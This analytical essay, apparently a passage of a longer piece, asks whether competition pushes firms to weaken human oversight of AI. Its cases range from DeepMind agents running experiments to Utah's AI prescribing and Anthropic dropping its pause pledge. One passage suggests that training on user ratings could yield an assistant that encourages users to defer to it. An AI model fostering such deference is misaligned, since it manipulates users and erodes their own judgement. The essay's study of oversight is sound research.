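In October 2026, Google reported how far AI had automated the work of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work.

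The 88 per cent figure measures involvement, not oversight. An engineer can steer a change by describing what the code should do, then accept whatever the AI writes without reading it. Someone may also have carefully reviewed the other 12 per cent after an AI wrote it unaided. Nor can a single figure show whether people's involvement is shrinking.

People are most likely still involved because the AI is not reliable enough to work without them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents, AI systems that program on their own, perform in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI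 development. A laboratory that dismissed its researchers would lose a great deal of work, so for now competition gives it a reason to keep them. The displacement argument concerns AI that makes decisions better than people do, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

However, checking work is already becoming more time-consuming relative to producing it. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) says that the bottleneck in her team at Google moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports another Google employee's complaint about "human review delays" and slow testing.

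Suppose a change to a program takes five hours to write and one hour to review. Dropping the review would let the same team make a fifth more changes. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, dropping the review would let the team make three times as many changes as it could with review. The company would then be much more tempted to drop the review, even if it had no rivals and the reviewer worked as fast as before.

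Google DeepMind has since delegated more. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, said in November that agents now choose and run some of the experiments for the next Gemini, using a share of the laboratory's computing budget. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that people can still see the agents' reasoning, but that the laboratory has not disclosed the size of the share. Researchers presumably used to choose these experiments themselves. If so, they no longer decide in advance which of them to run, though they can inspect the agents' decisions.

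Two days after that report, the Financial Times published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. This is the best hint in Google's case that delegation brings a competitive advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Google's promise never to fully drop human oversight, which the company could keep with only one employee able to shut the system down.

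### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

In Utah, the state government decided how much oversight to remove. Nolla Health, which sells acne treatment through an app, announced that the state had authorised its AI to prescribe (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by physicians and a price starting at $4.99 a month.

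| Patients | What a physician does | Error rate that a perfect record could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column is a calculation and isn't part of the scheme. If the AI made a mistake with 3 per cent of patients, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of making none in the first hundred. A hundred patients without a mistake may be good enough evidence for acne cream, but it would be poor evidence for a drug that can kill.

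Nolla Health asked for the change and the state granted it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for the company for twelve months, but the state expressly does not endorse its use of AI. The company must still obey every law the state has not waived, and patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under those laws. Nolla Health may therefore have to pay for some of its AI's mistakes, unlike an insurer whose customers never discover that it wrongly refused their claims.

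The immediate cause here was a change in the law. V101.1's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026), a radio station's brief report, states that the programme aimed to lower costs and make access easier. Reliability matters too, since the stages give physicians a chance to find errors before they step back. Selection between companies cannot have been the cause. Nolla Health says its service is the first of its kind in the United States, so no clinic could already have lost patients to a competitor offering such a service.

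Competition may matter more later. A clinic that charges for a doctor's time will struggle to match $4.99 a month, and if it loses enough patients, it may ask Utah for the same exemption. That would be much better evidence for the displacement argument than the pilot.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest appeal to competition comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but it concerns a safety commitment, not oversight of a system in use. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026.

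Anthropic argued there that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its other reasons had less to do with rivals. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that one company could not achieve some of the stricter security measures alone. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk, and it separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take.

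This is adaptation within a unit, since Anthropic's managers changed a rule because of what they expected other companies to do. The promise had not made Anthropic shrink, and no rival without such a promise had driven it out of business.

Alder would dismiss its clerks to avoid closing, whereas Anthropic said that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Anthropic is in roughly the position of Mary in Elster's Assurance Game, who will join the union if she knows that the others will. If Anthropic meant what it said, it should accept a pause that also binds its rivals. But a company that earns money by carrying on has an obvious motive to believe that pausing alone could be harmful, and Cohen's self-deceptive elaboration allows for people who sincerely believe what suits them. Anthropic's response to an offer of a binding agreement would help to show whether safety or profit explains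 its decision to carry on.

### Handing over judgement without a rival

People also let AI decide things for them when they have no competitors. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that might lead someone to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make a decision that ought to reflect the person's own values. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, then came back for the next one.

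Two AI models, and no people, read the conversations. The first filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and the second, a stronger model, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones on a test set, more than 95 per cent were within one level. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" is within one level of both "mild" and "severe".

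Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the AI.

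About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. If competition were the main reason people give up their judgement, one might expect the opposite, since programmers face commercial competition and people writing love letters do not. But the study looked for decisions that involve personal values, so it would not count a programmer who accepts code without reading it. It therefore provides some evidence that people also give up their judgement for reasons other than competition, but it does not measure how much those reasons matter at work.

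Competition may still strengthen the habit. Users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average, and developers use such ratings to train their models. A developer trying to keep its users could therefore end up with an assistant that encourages people to defer to it, without anyone at the company intending this. Sharma and colleagues found that riskier conversations became more common in the feedback users sent between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell why, and it may only be that different people had started sending feedback.

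### Automated trading and airline crews

Older industries have had longer to respond to automation. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, put new software on seven of its eight servers and forgot the eighth. An old program on that server did not detect that the exchange had filled its orders, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes Knight traded nearly 400 million shares and lost more than $460 million. Staff had received 97 automatic emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Other firms rescued Knight within a week, and a rival merged with it the following year.

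This looks like selection against weak controls, and it worked because Knight bore most of the loss itself. It is less clear that the market selected against a lack of human oversight. Nobody can read orders that a computer sends thousands of times a minute, but someone could have read the emails, and deciding sooner to switch the system off would have saved most of the money.

American law already required better controls than Knight Capital had. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had adopted a rule that brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. Until then, some brokers had let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the market, partly because checks slowed the orders down. This is what we would expect if competition removes oversight. The rule took away the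 speed advantage of skipping checks by requiring every broker to run them. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule.

Software carries out the checks that the law protects. People still choose the limits, and the chief executive has to certify the controls each year, but people almost never approve individual orders any more.

Human oversight has lasted longer in airliners. Many jets once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. As automatic systems took over the engineer's work, manufacturers designed cockpits for two, and in 1981 a presidential task force in the United States accepted that this was safe. Airlines had a financial reason to drop the third crew member, and they could do so because technology had improved and regulators allowed it.

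Regulators have not allowed airlines to go below two pilots at the controls. American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, and European airlines also fly with two. Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific have worked on a system that would let one pilot fly alone at cruising height while the other rests. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The difficulties included a lone pilot who falls ill or asleep, a resting pilot who is still drowsy when an alarm wakes him, and the loss of a colleague who notices mistakes.

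Airlines compete hard on price, so the two-pilot rule is a good example of law holding back pressure to cut costs. But we can't learn from it what competition would do without the law, because every large airline flies with two pilots and there are none flying with one whose profits or accidents we could compare. Passengers might also refuse to fly with a lone pilot even if regulators allowed it, in which case airlines would keep the second pilot without the law.

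### Laws and agreements that could protect oversight

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to keep human oversight of AI. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its decisions and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As written, the law requires overseers to have effective power, not just a right to object, so a clerk with twenty seconds to read each case would not satisfy it.

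The duty was to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready and partly to reduce the burden on European businesses. Legislators then moved to postpone the duty until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission's wish to reduce the burden on businesses is some evidence for the warning by Kulveit and colleagues that countries will find such rules hard to keep while others do without them. But the change would delay the duty rather than repeal it, and the missing standards would have caused trouble even if Europe had no competitors.

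The Act also leaves out much of the economy. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but does not mention claims for damaged houses, so Alder and Birch could probably both dismiss their clerks without breaking this part of the law.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a law signed in July that makes Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditing developers won't stop an insurance company from replacing its clerks with AI. But audits could make it harder for a developer to drop its own safeguards quietly, and might reveal how much human checking remains.

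On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such an agreement would address the problem Anthropic described in February, because a careful laboratory would no longer have to stop alone.

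Such an agreement needs a measure that every laboratory accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that laboratories would use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, because it can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction.

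The objection seems right, and it also applies to rules about oversight. A limit on perplexity would do little to restrain a laboratory, just as a rule requiring an insurer to employ clerks would do little if the insurer stopped them from reading. Still, the competitor replied quickly and specifically, which Marx's mill owners rarely did. By early December the two companies had discussed a measure but had not agreed on a limit.

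Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff of the main Western laboratories, signed a statement asking the United States to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel unable to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that a company that slowed down would fail, because they could all be overestimating that risk, as Alder's managers might.

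### What nobody has measured

Competition itself makes some of the evidence hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

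Even simple figures about oversight are scarce. To learn whether Google's engineers still have effective control, it would help to know how long they spend reviewing each change, how often they reject one, and how many faults they miss. The same figures over several years would show whether control was declining. Comparing them with figures from a laboratory under less competitive pressure would give some idea of why.

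The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the cases above lets us compare the survival and growth of companies that are alike except in how much they oversee their AI. Google and Anthropic changed their own practices, Utah changed its rules for one company, and the airlines all have to carry the same number of pilots. Knight nearly failed, but one firm's disaster is little evidence of how often firms with weak controls get into serious trouble, or how much they earn in the meantime.

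Even if every company co-operated, it would be difficult to collect enough data. Suppose companies' yearly growth typically varies by 20 percentage points around the average, and oversight slows growth by 2 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect in one year, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 1,600 companies with oversight and as many without. If oversight slowed growth by 10 points, they would need about 63 of each. There are far fewer leading AI developers than that, so the evidence will probably have to come from insurers, clinics and other businesses that use AI.

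The companies would also have to be comparable. Those that drop oversight first may have the best AI or the boldest managers, and they might have grown faster anyway. A state could deal with this by running a larger version of Utah's pilot. It could license 126 prescribing services and draw lots to decide which half must keep a physician's approval for every patient. After a year it would know whether the unsupervised services had grown much faster, though it would not have learned much about rare disasters.
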